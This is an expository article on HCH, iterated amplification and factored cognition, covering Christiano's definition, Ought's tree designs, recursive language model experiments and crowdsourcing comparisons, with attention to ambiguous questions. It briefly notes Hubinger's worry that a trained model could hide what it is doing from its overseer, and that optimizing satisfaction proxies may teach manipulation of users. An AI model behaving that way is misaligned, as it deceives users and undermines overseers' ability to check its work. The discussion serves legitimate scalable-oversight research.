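# Recursive question answering by people who consult copies of themselves (HCH), and how it copes with ambiguous questions

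## What it means for a person to consult copies of themselves

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a model of a person who answers a question by asking copies of themselves about parts of it. Each copy may divide its part further and consult more copies. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what their users intend), proposed it in January 2016. It is mainly used to think about oversight. Some of the work that people would like to give to AI systems is too large for one person to check, and HCH describes how many small judgments by a person could be combined into a judgment of the whole.

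Nobody can build HCH as Christiano defined it, but people can approximate it by using paid workers or language models in place of the copies. Each stand-in sees one small question and little of its context. Because ordinary questions have more than one reading, two stand-ins working on parts of the same problem may choose different readings, and the mismatch may go undetected.

### The definition

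In a blog post later republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano imagined a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. The Hugh it imitates therefore also has a machine, which imitates a Hugh with a machine, and so on without end.

In a talk on open-ended questions, Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, used the example of whether someone who wears glasses should have laser eye surgery or keep wearing them. Suppose Hugh wants to know. He asks the machine, "What would each option cost me over ten years?" and "How likely is surgery to leave me with a lasting problem?" The machine answers the cost question as Hugh would if he had nothing else to think about and could use the machine himself. This copy of Hugh doesn't know the costs either, so he asks for the price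 of the operation and what he spends on glasses in a year. One copy looks up the price and another adds up receipts. Neither needs help, so the recursion stops there. Say they report 3,000 dollars and 150 dollars. The copy above them multiplies the yearly figure by ten and tells Hugh that glasses are 1,500 dollars cheaper. Hugh weighs that against what he heard about lasting problems and decides.

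The questions form a tree in which each question is a node and Hugh's own question is the root. Decomposition means splitting a question and saying how the answers fit together. In this tree, Hugh never saw a receipt, and the copy who added up the receipts never learned that anyone was considering surgery.

The definition doesn't guarantee that the recursion stops. Richard Kennaway pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post that if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh does the same, and the question is never answered. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this happens if Hugh passes questions on unchanged. But the process should finish if Hugh answers what he can, splits what he can't, and returns "I didn't know how to make progress" when he is stuck. Kennaway restated this as a rule that every subquestion must be smaller than its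 parent, in some ordering that cannot descend forever. He still doubted that the process gained much, since in his view it only returns what an unaided Hugh would have said, faster. That may be true of a Hugh with unlimited time and patience, but the real Hugh has only an afternoon, so most of what he wants is to get sooner an answer that might otherwise take him ten thousand afternoons.

The infinite version cannot be achieved in practice, for reasons Rafael Harth gave in the same comments. HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and of the time each copy gets to think. Every scheme in the family needs infinitely many copies of one person, and each copy who asks a question has to freeze until the whole subtree below has finished. Christiano called HCH an "inaccessible ideal" but valued it for being exact. People talk loosely about what someone would conclude on mature reflection,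 and he thought HCH was the best precise statement of that idea available, though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

### Versions that someone could build

Christiano gave three realizable variants, each of which replaces the perfect machine with something that exists.

- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P. Its output is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, one that learns by trying to score well. Its output is whatever A produces when it maximises the evaluation given by a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
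- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a prediction market. Its output is the market's forecast of what a human will say after consulting that same market.

Christiano warned that HCHᴾ is totally different from "P's prediction of HCH". To predict HCH, the algorithm would have to guess the output of an infinite tree, and nobody can ever show it an example. Computing HCHᴾ only requires it to guess what a real person will say after using the current algorithm, which we can find out by asking the person. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but be easier to implement.

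Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, another version of the same text, similarly says that in reinforcement learning, an algorithm that maximised the score HCH itself would give seems much more likely to act well than max-HCHᴬ. But nobody can supply HCH's scores, so there is nothing to train on. The variants that can be built use a poorer target because a living person can give feedback on it.

None of the three systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCHᴬ could probably be as capable and that the other two probably couldn't. He also saw a tension between capability and faithfulness, because the more guarded the human is about the machine's output, the more likely the system is to reflect the human's interests, but the less it can do. He left open whether a prudent person could have both.

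### More than one machine can fit the definition

The definition is circular, and circular definitions can have several solutions. Let f(M) be the answers Hugh gives when he has machine M. HCH is a machine that satisfies M = f(M), called a fixed point of f. If Hugh passes every question to the machine and repeats its answer, then f(M) = M for every M, so every machine satisfies the definition, including one that answers "Tuesday" to every question.

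A commenter named cousin_it put the objection to Christiano with stranger cases. The machine might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person reading it into returning the same answer. Or it might answer, irrationally, that God exists and that a proof of this can't be communicated, and each copy hears this from the copy it consults and repeats it. Both machines satisfy the definition. Since anyone who uses HCH will approximate it without simulating a crowd of people, cousin_it asked whether the approximation would find the right solution.

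Christiano conceded that if the queries aren't well-founded, HCH isn't uniquely defined even for a fully specified human. He thought that where a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method happening to find the right one.

"Well-founded" means that every chain of subquestions ends, which is enough to determine every answer in a finite tree. The copies at the bottom consult nobody, so Hugh alone fixes their answers (assuming that he always responds to the same page in the same way). Their answers fix those of the copies one level up, and so on to the root. A budget, meaning a cap on the further calls a node may make, guarantees that every chain ends. Well-foundedness rules out beliefs that no copy arrived at, but it doesn't stop a copy near the bottom from writing something persuasive and wrong that everyone above accepts.

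### Where the training signal comes from

This thought experiment about judgment became a proposal for machine learning because training requires many judgments. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal, the measure of how well a model is doing, can come from. A program can compute the winner of a game of Go, and a person can supply the right labels for images. Neither approach works for setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because a single human can't do the task or take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Developers then tend to use a measurable substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimizes hard for the substitute may learn to manipulate the users.

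One worked example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model could be trained to imitate human verdicts on such designs, which may be far from the best available, or to predict how real systems turn out, which takes ten years per data point. A person can instead ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Eventually the questions become simple enough that a person can answer them, or at least tell a good answer from a bad one. To combine the answers, the person also has to make value judgments, such as how much delay a cheaper tunnel is worth.

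Researchers still describe the idea this way. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists iterated amplification, the training method that came out of this work, alongside debate between models as a proposed way to extend human judgment with AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification as a way to build a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones.

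### The training loop of 2018

The method involves a human expert, H, and two models. X, the model in training, answers questions. H′ learns to imitate H, but only in splitting questions and combining answers. Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel.

1. H receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and gets an answer to it from the current X. H does this a fixed number of times and then writes a final answer. The system stores the whole transcript.
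2. H′ learns from these transcripts to predict H's decisions: which subquestion to ask next, and what to conclude from the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X learns from those pairs, by ordinary supervised learning, to give the final answer straight from the question.

In amplification, H, or H′ in H's place, works with several calls to X. This combination, which the paper writes as Amplifyᴴ(X), should do better than X alone. Process 4 is distillation, which condenses the slow combined system into one fast model. The name "distillation" comes from Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, where she compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero. That Go program used a neural network to guide its search, then trained the network to match the search's results. Unlike Go, the scheme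 has no external score, so what counts as a good answer depends only on how H chooses to split questions and combine answers.

H′ reduces the amount of work the human has to do. Splitting questions and combining answers is simpler than solving the task, so a model should learn it from far fewer examples. H′ must keep learning throughout training, because X's answers keep changing.

At the start, the model X answers at random. The human H ignores these answers and answers whatever is easy enough to answer unaided, and X learns to copy H's answers. H can then use X's help with easy questions to answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. H splits questions only one level at a time, but depth builds up across rounds because X learns to answer in one step what used to take a round of subquestions. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.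 However, it no longer builds the tree of subquestions, and it may reach its answers through steps that no human took.

One of the paper's tasks shows this. The model X is given a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another, and must find where an item x lands after k applications of it. The decomposition halves k. For example, applying σ five times takes two subquestions, where x lands after two applications and where that item lands after two more, followed by a look-up for the last step. Two or three applications need only look-ups, so X learns those without help from itself. It can then help with four to seven applications, then with eight to fifteen, and two more doublings take it to 63.

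The four other tasks of the same kind were working out the value of a variable from a chain of assignments, adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding which labelled tree a point belongs to. As of 2018, X had learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with a model trained on the correct answers. Each question took about twice as much computation, but Iterated Amplification needed less supervision. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer, depending on the task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples.

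The experiments showed that the loop can be stable and efficient even though its target keeps changing and nobody supplies the correct answers. They tested little else. A hand-coded algorithm played H in place of a human, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce. Every task had a computable right answer, which made results easy to check, but the intended applications lack such answers. The training questions also covered every subquestion that would come up, which the designer would have to arrange in a realistic setting.

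The experiments also don't show what happens when copies misread an ambiguous question. Every fact and question in these tasks was a short string of symbols with one meaning, so no copy could misread it. In two of the tasks, every question began with a symbol that marked its type. Requests for basic facts, such as a single step of the permutation, always got the correct answer, and the decomposer returned a question mark when the replies it received were inconsistent or inconclusive.

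Later work used ordinary language for decomposition but did not always keep the training loop. In *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a language model write subquestions, then answered each one in its own context, without the others. This is close to a one-level tree with a model in place of Hugh. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) breaks a task into a tree of local subtasks so that a non-expert user can steer it by choosing and ranking options, and cites the 2018 paper as an inspiration.

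### Is the tree any good, and does the model match it?

Anyone judging such a scheme needs to ask separately whether the ideal tree would give good answers if it existed and whether the trained model stays close to that tree.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, makes this distinction using the terms outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is the question of whether we would like a model that really pursued its training objective. For a model that learns to imitate a human who has the model's help, the objective leads in the limit to HCH, so outer alignment depends on whether HCH is trustworthy. Inner alignment is the question of whether training produces a model that pursues the objective at all. Hubinger notes that reaching the HCH limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

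Opinions differ on how much a tree of copies could accomplish. In 2018, Christiano was asked what ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten queries. He guessed that it was roughly equivalent to going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also pass each other pointers (labels for material they need not read). Such a tree holds about 1.1 billion person-days, or some three million years of work. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough to get fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like. This matters because the total is irrelevant if people can't do their share of the work in a day. Hubinger also worries that some hard problems may need flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers an alternative method for tasks that don't decompose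 easily.

The best available reply, from Christiano and colleagues, is that the copies need not collaborate efficiently. If ten copies working together do ten per cent better than one alone, the model can learn from their work. Unlike a human team, the copies also have no office politics and can work one after another. This is persuasive for a single round. But the argument requires collaboration to keep helping round after round, at levels of difficulty where nobody has watched a human try, and an inefficient split of the question doesn't help if it loses the question's meaning.

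Whether the model matches the tree is a separate problem. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* criticises the scheme but has no real objection to the distillation step, and treats its success as more an empirical question than a theoretical one. That seems right for ordinary error, which one can measure. In the 2018 experiments the combined system was slightly less accurate at each new depth than X had been one level down, because several replies had to be right at once. If a node needs three correct replies and each is independently right 95 per cent of the time, all three are right only 86 per cent of the time. Hubinger is more worried, because a model could also learn to hide what it is doing from its overseer, and average accuracy would not reveal that.

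The distinction helps diagnose failures. When a scheme built on models gives a bad answer, its designers can put the same tree of questions to people. If the people answer correctly, the model is at fault. If they make the same mistake, better training will only make the model reproduce it more faithfully. Misread questions can easily cause this second kind of failure. Perfect copies of Hugh can still take the same word in different senses when each sees a different part of the problem, because how a copy interprets a question depends on what else is on the page.

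## Setting up the tree: what each copy sees, may do and may spend

Anyone who builds a tree has to decide what each copy sees, what they may do, and how much help they may call on. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* lays out the options, mostly by reviewing Christiano's proposals. It starts from a worker, H, who has 15 minutes for one short task. It then defines a scheme as a function f(x, n) that takes a task x and produces a solution with at most n calls to H.

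### One person, a chain or a tree

The simplest scheme gives the task to one person and returns whatever they say:

f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves the problems that H can solve in 15 minutes and no others, however large n is.

Iteration spends the calls one after another. Each person sees the task, the number of calls remaining, and what the previous person wrote. With three calls:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

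The person in the innermost call goes first. They get the task, learn that two calls remain, and start from an empty draft, "init". The next person gets the resulting notes with one call remaining, and the last person turns the notes into an answer. A long chain can do a lot of sketching and revising, as long as each person can read the notes and add to them in 15 minutes. Ought's relay programming trial explored this approach with coding puzzles.

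Recursion lets each person call on others while they work:

f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)

The second argument is the help available to H, which consists of further instances of H who can make calls of their own, up to n calls in the whole tree. If n has no limit, this is HCH. Ought wanted a limit because it hoped to guarantee that some finite amount of computation is enough to reach any achievable quality of solution on any task. Proving this requires first defining what f does when n is finite.

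A tree is harder to run than a chain, but it can use far more memory than fits in one context. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) compares two kinds of language model. A recursive model can "call", which opens a fresh context for a subtask, and "return", which sends back the answer and discards the working. A summarising model keeps everything in one context and summarises it when it fills up, much like a chain of people passing notes. If the context holds S symbols, a summarising model can at best solve what a computer could solve with about S symbols of memory. A recursive model with the same context can solve anything a computer could solve in up to roughly 2 to the power S steps, because the parents' contexts stay in storage while a child works.

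However, the advantage depends on depth. With a fixed number of levels, recursion can do no more than good notes can, and the full result may need an exponentially deep tree. The theorem also covers only what a suitable model could compute, not whether anyone would find the right decomposition. The reasons to use a four-level tree are therefore practical ones, namely that people can work in parallel and each person has less to read.

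### What is on the page

Each copy works in a workspace, which in Ought's example has three parts: the question, a body that collects subquestions and their answers, and the reply. Suppose the task is "What is 351 × 5019?" and the copy at the root splits 351 into 300, 50 and 1. One way to fill in the workspaces is as follows.

| Question | Body | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is 351 × 5019? | 300 × 5019 = 1,505,700; 50 × 5019 = 250,950 | 1,761,669 |
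| What is 300 × 5019? | 3 × 5019 = 15,057 | 1,505,700 |
| What is 50 × 5019? | 5 × 5019 = 25,095 | 250,950 |
| What is 3 × 5019? | (empty) | 15,057 |
| What is 5 × 5019? | (empty) | 25,095 |

The root adds the last 5,019 without help.

In the version that Ought (2018) presented in a talk, a copy can reply, write notes on a scratchpad or ask a subquestion, and it has no other contact with anything outside its workspace. This isolation is meant to make the record usable as training data. If a different person handles each workspace, for no more than about 15 minutes, nobody builds up knowledge that is missing from the record, so it contains everything a person had in front of them when they acted. Ought describes the person as a function from the contents of a workspace to an action, and the system as a function from the workspace and the action to new workspaces. For example, asking a subquestion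 creates a new workspace for the child and adds a reference to it in the parent's workspace.

The designer also has to decide what the parent keeps. In the basic recursive model of Yang and colleagues, the parent gets the child's answer but no longer has the text of the question. But in their experiments on logic puzzles, the parent saw the question next to the answer, and every child saw the original puzzle. The resulting model, trained only on easy and medium puzzles, solved 98 per cent of the easy ones, 95 per cent of the medium ones and 64 per cent of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50.

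There is some evidence that isolation also helps a model learn the right thing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained two small models on the same worked arithmetic problems. One saw only the current subproblem, while the other saw the full written working. Both became nearly perfect on new problems like those in training. When the working was 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, the isolated model got 99.3 per cent right and the other 24.5 per cent. Beyond five times the limit, the figures were 76.4 and 9.7 per cent.

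This is partly because a model that sees everything can find shortcuts. In one test, a number from deep in the working always matched the final answer during training, but not afterwards. The model with the full view kept copying that number 92.7 per cent of the time, while the isolated model, which couldn't see it, still got 87.3 per cent of answers right.

These results apply only when the text of a subproblem is enough to determine its correct answer, as it is in arithmetic. An ambiguous question doesn't meet this condition, because what the asker meant may be clear only from the parent's page, which isolation hides along with the distractions.

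### Budgets

A limit on the whole tree is useful only if each copy knows their share of it. Ought therefore attaches a budget to each workspace, a solution it took from code by Christiano. A copy who asks a subquestion states the most it may spend. The reply includes the amount actually spent, which the system deducts from the asker's budget.

Suppose the person at the root of the multiplication tree starts with ten calls. They allow four for 300 × 5019, including the call to the copy who answers it. That copy asks one question of their own and reports using two calls, so the root has eight left. Answering 50 × 5019 also takes two calls, which leaves six that the root didn't need.

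Budgets make sure that the tree ends, and they let a parent spend more on the parts that matter. But the parent has to set the allowance before anyone has worked on the subquestion. If they set it too low, the child has to guess, and the parent may mistake the guess for a considered answer unless the child admits to guessing.

A copy with a large budget can also use some of it for planning. In the example from Ought's talk, the copy first asks what approach to take to the problem, then asks for the result of carrying out that approach. Planning helps because a person with 15 minutes is unlikely to think of the best way to split a hard question. A larger budget for the planning question may completely change the rest of the tree.

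### Who waits for the answer

Hugh's machine answers instantly, but people take time to reply. If H's 15 minutes keep running while H waits for a reply, everyone below the root has to finish within the same 15 minutes, which defeats the purpose of having a tree. Ought considered three ways to deal with this.

- Stop the clock while H waits. H can then go on thinking about the problem for as long as the subquestions take, so the time limit no longer limits much.
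- Stop the clock, and give the workspace to someone else when the reply arrives. One worker handles everything up to the first subquestion, another everything up to the next. Anything that a worker had in mind but didn't write down is lost.
- Have H write a short program that combines the replies, and then leave. "Add the numbers" would do for the multiplication. But no person reads the replies, so nobody can change course if they turn out to be odd.

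Ought preferred to hand the workspace over to a new worker, and thought the loss was probably acceptable as long as workers could leave notes. That seems right for questions with one meaning. But each new worker has to interpret an ambiguous question again, so within a single node, one person can split the question in one sense and another can combine the answers in a different sense.

### Pointers

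So far, every question and reply has had to fit on a page. A copy can't ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car, because the question would have to include the novel. Nor can a copy delegate writing an essay on architecture, because the essay wouldn't fit in the reply.

Pointers lift this restriction. When the asker puts part of a message in square brackets, the recipient sees a label in its place. For example, "What is [300] × [5019]?" might arrive as "What is #1 × #2?" The recipient can open a label or pass it on unopened. A copy that opens the label for a novel might see the first few sentences and another label for the rest. In the same way, a tree can sort a list of a million items even though no one in it could read the whole list.

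The content a pointer refers to never changes. Ought chose this so that H would have the simple job of giving the most helpful reply to whoever asked. If a copy could alter the novel, the change would affect people elsewhere in the tree who had never asked that copy anything, and it would be much less clear what a helpful copy should do.

A tree or a chain with pointers can run any computer program. Each person can carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, while pointers link the cells of its tape. But as Ought said in the talk, when a tree fails at a problem, it's because people who each work for a few minutes couldn't come up with the right program, not because the tree couldn't run it.

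Pointers also make some misunderstandings harder to notice. A copy who passes on "the contract in #1" without opening it can't tell that #1 contains two contracts.

### Follow-up messages

In a basic tree, each exchange consists of one question and one answer. Christiano's "Strong HCH" lets a copy continue the conversation. In Ought's account, a copy first creates an agent that hasn't seen anything yet and gets back a pointer to it, @1. When the copy sends a message to @1, they receive a reply and a new pointer, @2, which stands for the same agent after that exchange. The old pointer still works, and the copy can give either pointer to someone else.

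Suppose Hugh hears that laser surgery costs 3,000 dollars and wonders whether that covers one eye or both. In a basic tree he would have to ask a new copy, who doesn't know where the figure came from. With follow-up messages he can ask @2, who still has the price list. If he later sends @2 a different question, that agent will know about the price but not about his question about the eyes, because @2 refers to the agent as it was before he asked it.

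Nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume it twice, so Ought uses the workspace instead. A different worker can pick up each message, read what has happened so far and carry on. How well this works depends on how much of their knowledge the earlier worker wrote down. For example, the workspace might include the price list but not the reason for choosing that clinic. Follow-up messages also turn the workspace into a running log rather than a single question and reply.

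If copies in the tree can write to an outside user, they need a further rule, because two copies who both write will interfere with each other. Ought suggests a pointer to the user that no copy can duplicate. A copy who passes the pointer on loses it. Sending the user a message uses up the pointer and returns a new one.

### Edits

Copies can only add to the workspaces described so far. If they may also overwrite what is there, the page stays short, and each person can make one small improvement without taking on the whole question. But people who see only the latest version don't know what was crossed out or why, as someone working alone for an hour would, and they may well put it back in. Ought thought it was probably best, in this case, to stop imitating one continuous worker and give each person 15 minutes to make a single change.

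In a basic tree, a child can't correct its mistakes after replying. A more ambitious design keeps every workspace open after that point. Each one starts with an empty answer, and the system keeps asking people to improve it or pass. The system marks a workspace as stale, meaning it needs another look, when someone changes a reply it received or rewords the question it was given. This should help with unclear questions, since a parent who finds that a child misunderstood can reword the question and have it worked on again.

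The difficulty is deciding which workspace to open next. The people in the tree can't choose, because each sees only one, so an algorithm has to. Ought suggested that cycling through all the workspaces might be good enough in theory, but expected the choice to make a big difference to efficiency in practice. Its best guess about budgets was to start each subquestion with a small share and add to it later.

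### What a tree costs

If every copy above the bottom level asks three subquestions, a tree with four levels below the root has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 nodes. At 15 minutes per node, the whole tree takes 30.25 hours of work.

How long the root waits depends on when the copies ask their subquestions. If every copy asks all three at once, each level can work in parallel, and the answer takes five times 15 minutes, or 75 minutes. (This counts each node's 15 minutes once, however the copy divides them between asking and combining.) Working in parallel also requires 81 people to be free at the same moment. If every copy waits for one reply before asking the next question, only one person works at a time, and the answer takes the full 30.25 hours.

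With ten levels below the root, there are (3¹¹ − 1) / 2 = 88,573 nodes and about 22,143 hours of work, which is around 11 years for one person working full-time. Done in parallel, the work would take under three hours, but the bottom level would need 59,049 people. Wider trees grow faster. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a person who has 15 minutes and 100 equally capable assistants, each of whom has 100 more. With the root, those two levels make 10,101 nodes and about 2,525 hours of work.

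Mistakes also accumulate. If each node is independently right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, a tree of 121 nodes gives the right answer about 30 per cent of the time, and a tree of 88,573 nodes practically never does. Real trees should be somewhat less fragile, because a parent can sometimes see that a reply makes no sense. Still, more calls mean more chances for a mistake, and Ought concluded that a scheme has to amplify reliability along with capability.

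Storing answers for reuse saves some of the work. Letting models handle individual nodes saves more, but not enough. If they handled 90 per cent of the ten-level tree, about 8,857 nodes would remain, or some 2,214 hours of work. Since each extra level triples the tree, a little over two more levels would cancel the saving. Ought concluded that models have to replace entire subtrees. Distillation does this one small tree at a time, so nobody has to build the large tree. This is also why Ought was happy to consider decompositions that would take an absurd amount of work to carry out by hand.

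### Trees that run on models

Model calls are much cheaper than people's time, so it has also become practical to run full trees with a model at every node. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. Ought released a software library for this kind of work in 2022. The tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses "recipe" to mean a program that describes how to break down a task. In 2023 Ought described iterated decomposition, a way of improving recipes in which a person looks for the step that goes wrong and refines it.

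People designed the decomposition in all of these, whereas *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves it to the model. The system stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session. The root model sees only the prompt's length, its beginning and how to access the rest. It then writes code that cuts the prompt into pieces, calls a model on each piece and saves the replies in other variables. Only a short description of any printed output goes back into its context. The run ends when the root model sets a variable called Final.

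Most of this is in Ought's taxonomy. The variables correspond to pointers, and the code corresponds to H's short program for combining replies, except that the model can look at the results and write more code. The important difference from earlier agent systems is that code makes the calls. A model can therefore write a loop that delegates a subtask for every line of a long document, or for every pair of lines, instead of the handful it would delegate if it had to spell out each one in words.

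Zhang and colleagues also varied the permitted depth. At depth 0 the model has the Python session but can't call anyone. At depth 1 it can call plain models, and at depths 2 and 3 the models it calls can also make calls. The table gives scores out of 100 on two tests. In OOLONG the model has to label nearly every entry in a long list and count the labels, and in OOLONG-Pairs it has to consider nearly every pair of entries.

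| Set-up | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

More than half of GPT-5's improvement on OOLONG-Pairs appeared at depth 0, where there is no tree, so it came from keeping the prompt outside the context and working on it with code. Subcalls added a good deal more. Allowing more than one level of subcalls raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs, barely changed it on OOLONG, and lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on both. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's drop to its frequent syntax errors, which spread when the called models also write code. OOLONG has only 50 questions and OOLONG-Pairs only 20, so differences of a few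 points mean little. The GPT-5 trees also used the smaller GPT-5-mini for subcalls, so GPT-5 was not consulting copies of itself.

On average, a depth-1 run on OOLONG-Pairs cost 33 cents, against 16 cents for GPT-5 alone. Across the tests, the typical run was cheaper than a plain GPT-5 call, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer pushed up the average. Zhang and colleagues list exploding subcall costs among the problems still to solve, and one would expect such costs in a tree where nobody sets budgets.

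How the model splits a problem also matters a great deal. On a test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent of problems alone, 50.6 per cent as a recursive model, and 65.6 per cent as a recursive model with hints about how to split the problems. On the mathematics part, it solved 26.0 per cent alone, only 5.6 per cent as a recursive model without hints, and 32.0 per cent with them.

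Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated some of these experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and judged deeper recursion unfavourably. On a simple search for a hidden item in a long text, DeepSeek was right every time without recursion, 85 per cent of the time at depth 1 and 70 per cent at depth 2. The average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. On OOLONG, Kimi's score fell from 86.6 without recursion to 60.0 at depth 1 and 55.0 at depth 2. Each condition was run only once, on 20 questions, so the difference between 85 and 70 per cent is three questions and could easily be chance. The slowdown is too large to be chance. DeepSeek's score on OOLONG rose from 0 without recursion to 42.1 at depth 1, but Wang notes that without recursion it had found the answers and only failed to put them in the required format.

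In one of Wang's failures, the question asked for the special "magic numbers" in a text, meaning arbitrary numbers hidden there as part of the test. At depth 2, DeepSeek replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang counts this as a hallucination caused by losing track of the text. It is also a good answer under the more usual reading of the question, which a copy might well choose if they couldn't see the text.

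Models may do better with depth if someone trains them for it. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained one model to work at every node of the tree. Each node earns a reward for succeeding at its own task, plus a bonus for the success of the tasks it hands out:

reward = own success + λ × (average success of its children)

With λ = 0.4, a node that succeeds and has two of its three children succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. The formula averages the children's results rather than adding them up, so a node can't raise its reward just by creating more children. In a synthetic crafting game, where making one item requires first making others, the trained model delegated up to ten levels deep and solved harder tasks than any it had trained on. When subtasks could run in parallel, it finished up to 2.5 times faster than a model working alone.

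Gandhi and colleagues kept the trees finite by limiting their depth and the number of steps each agent could take. These limits are easier to administer than Ought's budgets, but they give less control over the total work because a single step can create many child agents.

In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) make each node a complete agent with files, tools and the ability to plan. With GPT-5 as the model throughout, their system scored 81.36 per cent on a version of OOLONG, compared with 71.75 per cent for the Codex coding agent. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) combines recursion with Ought's iteration by calling several fresh instances of the same recursive model, one after another.

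Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether a model that learns to split short tasks can also split long ones. They trained a recursive model on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Its score on the long versions rose roughly in step with its training score, whereas the same model without recursion improved in training but much less on the long versions. They attribute this to each call still receiving a familiar kind of input, even though the whole task is new. They then trained a different model, RLM-27B, on synthetic data. Across eight difficult tests, it scored on average 26.9 per cent higher than the untrained model in the same recursive set-up and used about half as many tokens.

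All this training needs a way to tell whether a subtask went well, which is much harder than checking the final answer because the model makes up the subtasks as it goes. In the crafting game, a program could check every item. Gandhi and colleagues had no such program for questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, so they used GPT-5-mini as a judge. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, train the model itself to write the criteria for judging its subtasks, and report that learning to judge them also made it better at solving them. Both of these model-based methods will reward a child's misreading of the question if the judge misreads it the same way.

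## Whether the scheme differs in practice from a crowdsourcing pipeline

William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, pictured HCH as a job on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. A worker called Bob receives a question of reasonable length in ordinary language. He sees nothing else and thinks about it only briefly. He then either answers it himself or asks other workers subquestions and uses their replies to form an answer. Saunders thought this picture was an incomplete reason to expect HCH to be safe. But it accurately describes what people in the tree do, and anyone with a Mechanical Turk account and some money could try it.

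A tree of people may just be a crowdsourcing pipeline, a workflow that sends small paid tasks to many online workers and combines their results. If so, anyone setting up such a tree can learn from the pipelines researchers have built since about 2010, especially from their failures.

Ought thinks crowdsourcing is useful evidence but calls the similarity superficial, and names two differences. On Mechanical Turk, the requester (who posts and pays for the task) has usually split up the work in advance, so the workers don't have to. On projects such as Wikipedia, contributors can spend years building expertise on a subject, while a copy in one of Ought's trials had ten minutes.

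The point about expertise distinguishes a tree from Wikipedia and from the Polymath Project, which began in 2009 when the mathematician Timothy Gowers posted a hard problem on his blog and asked others to help solve it. Polymath contributors could stay with a problem for as long as they liked. But the point doesn't distinguish a tree from Mechanical Turk, where workers also spend only minutes on a task. For paid crowds, then, Ought's case for a difference depends on who splits up the work.

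Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, describes how Mechanical Turk works. Requesters post tasks and state the pay. They can restrict a task to, for example, workers in one country or those with an approval rate above 97 per cent on earlier tasks. Workers choose tasks from the list, and the requester pays after approving the result. In February 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected the descriptions of 13,449 groups of tasks from the site and found that the most common payment was three cents. Someone who gets three cents for labelling a picture has nothing to split, so Ought is right about the usual case.

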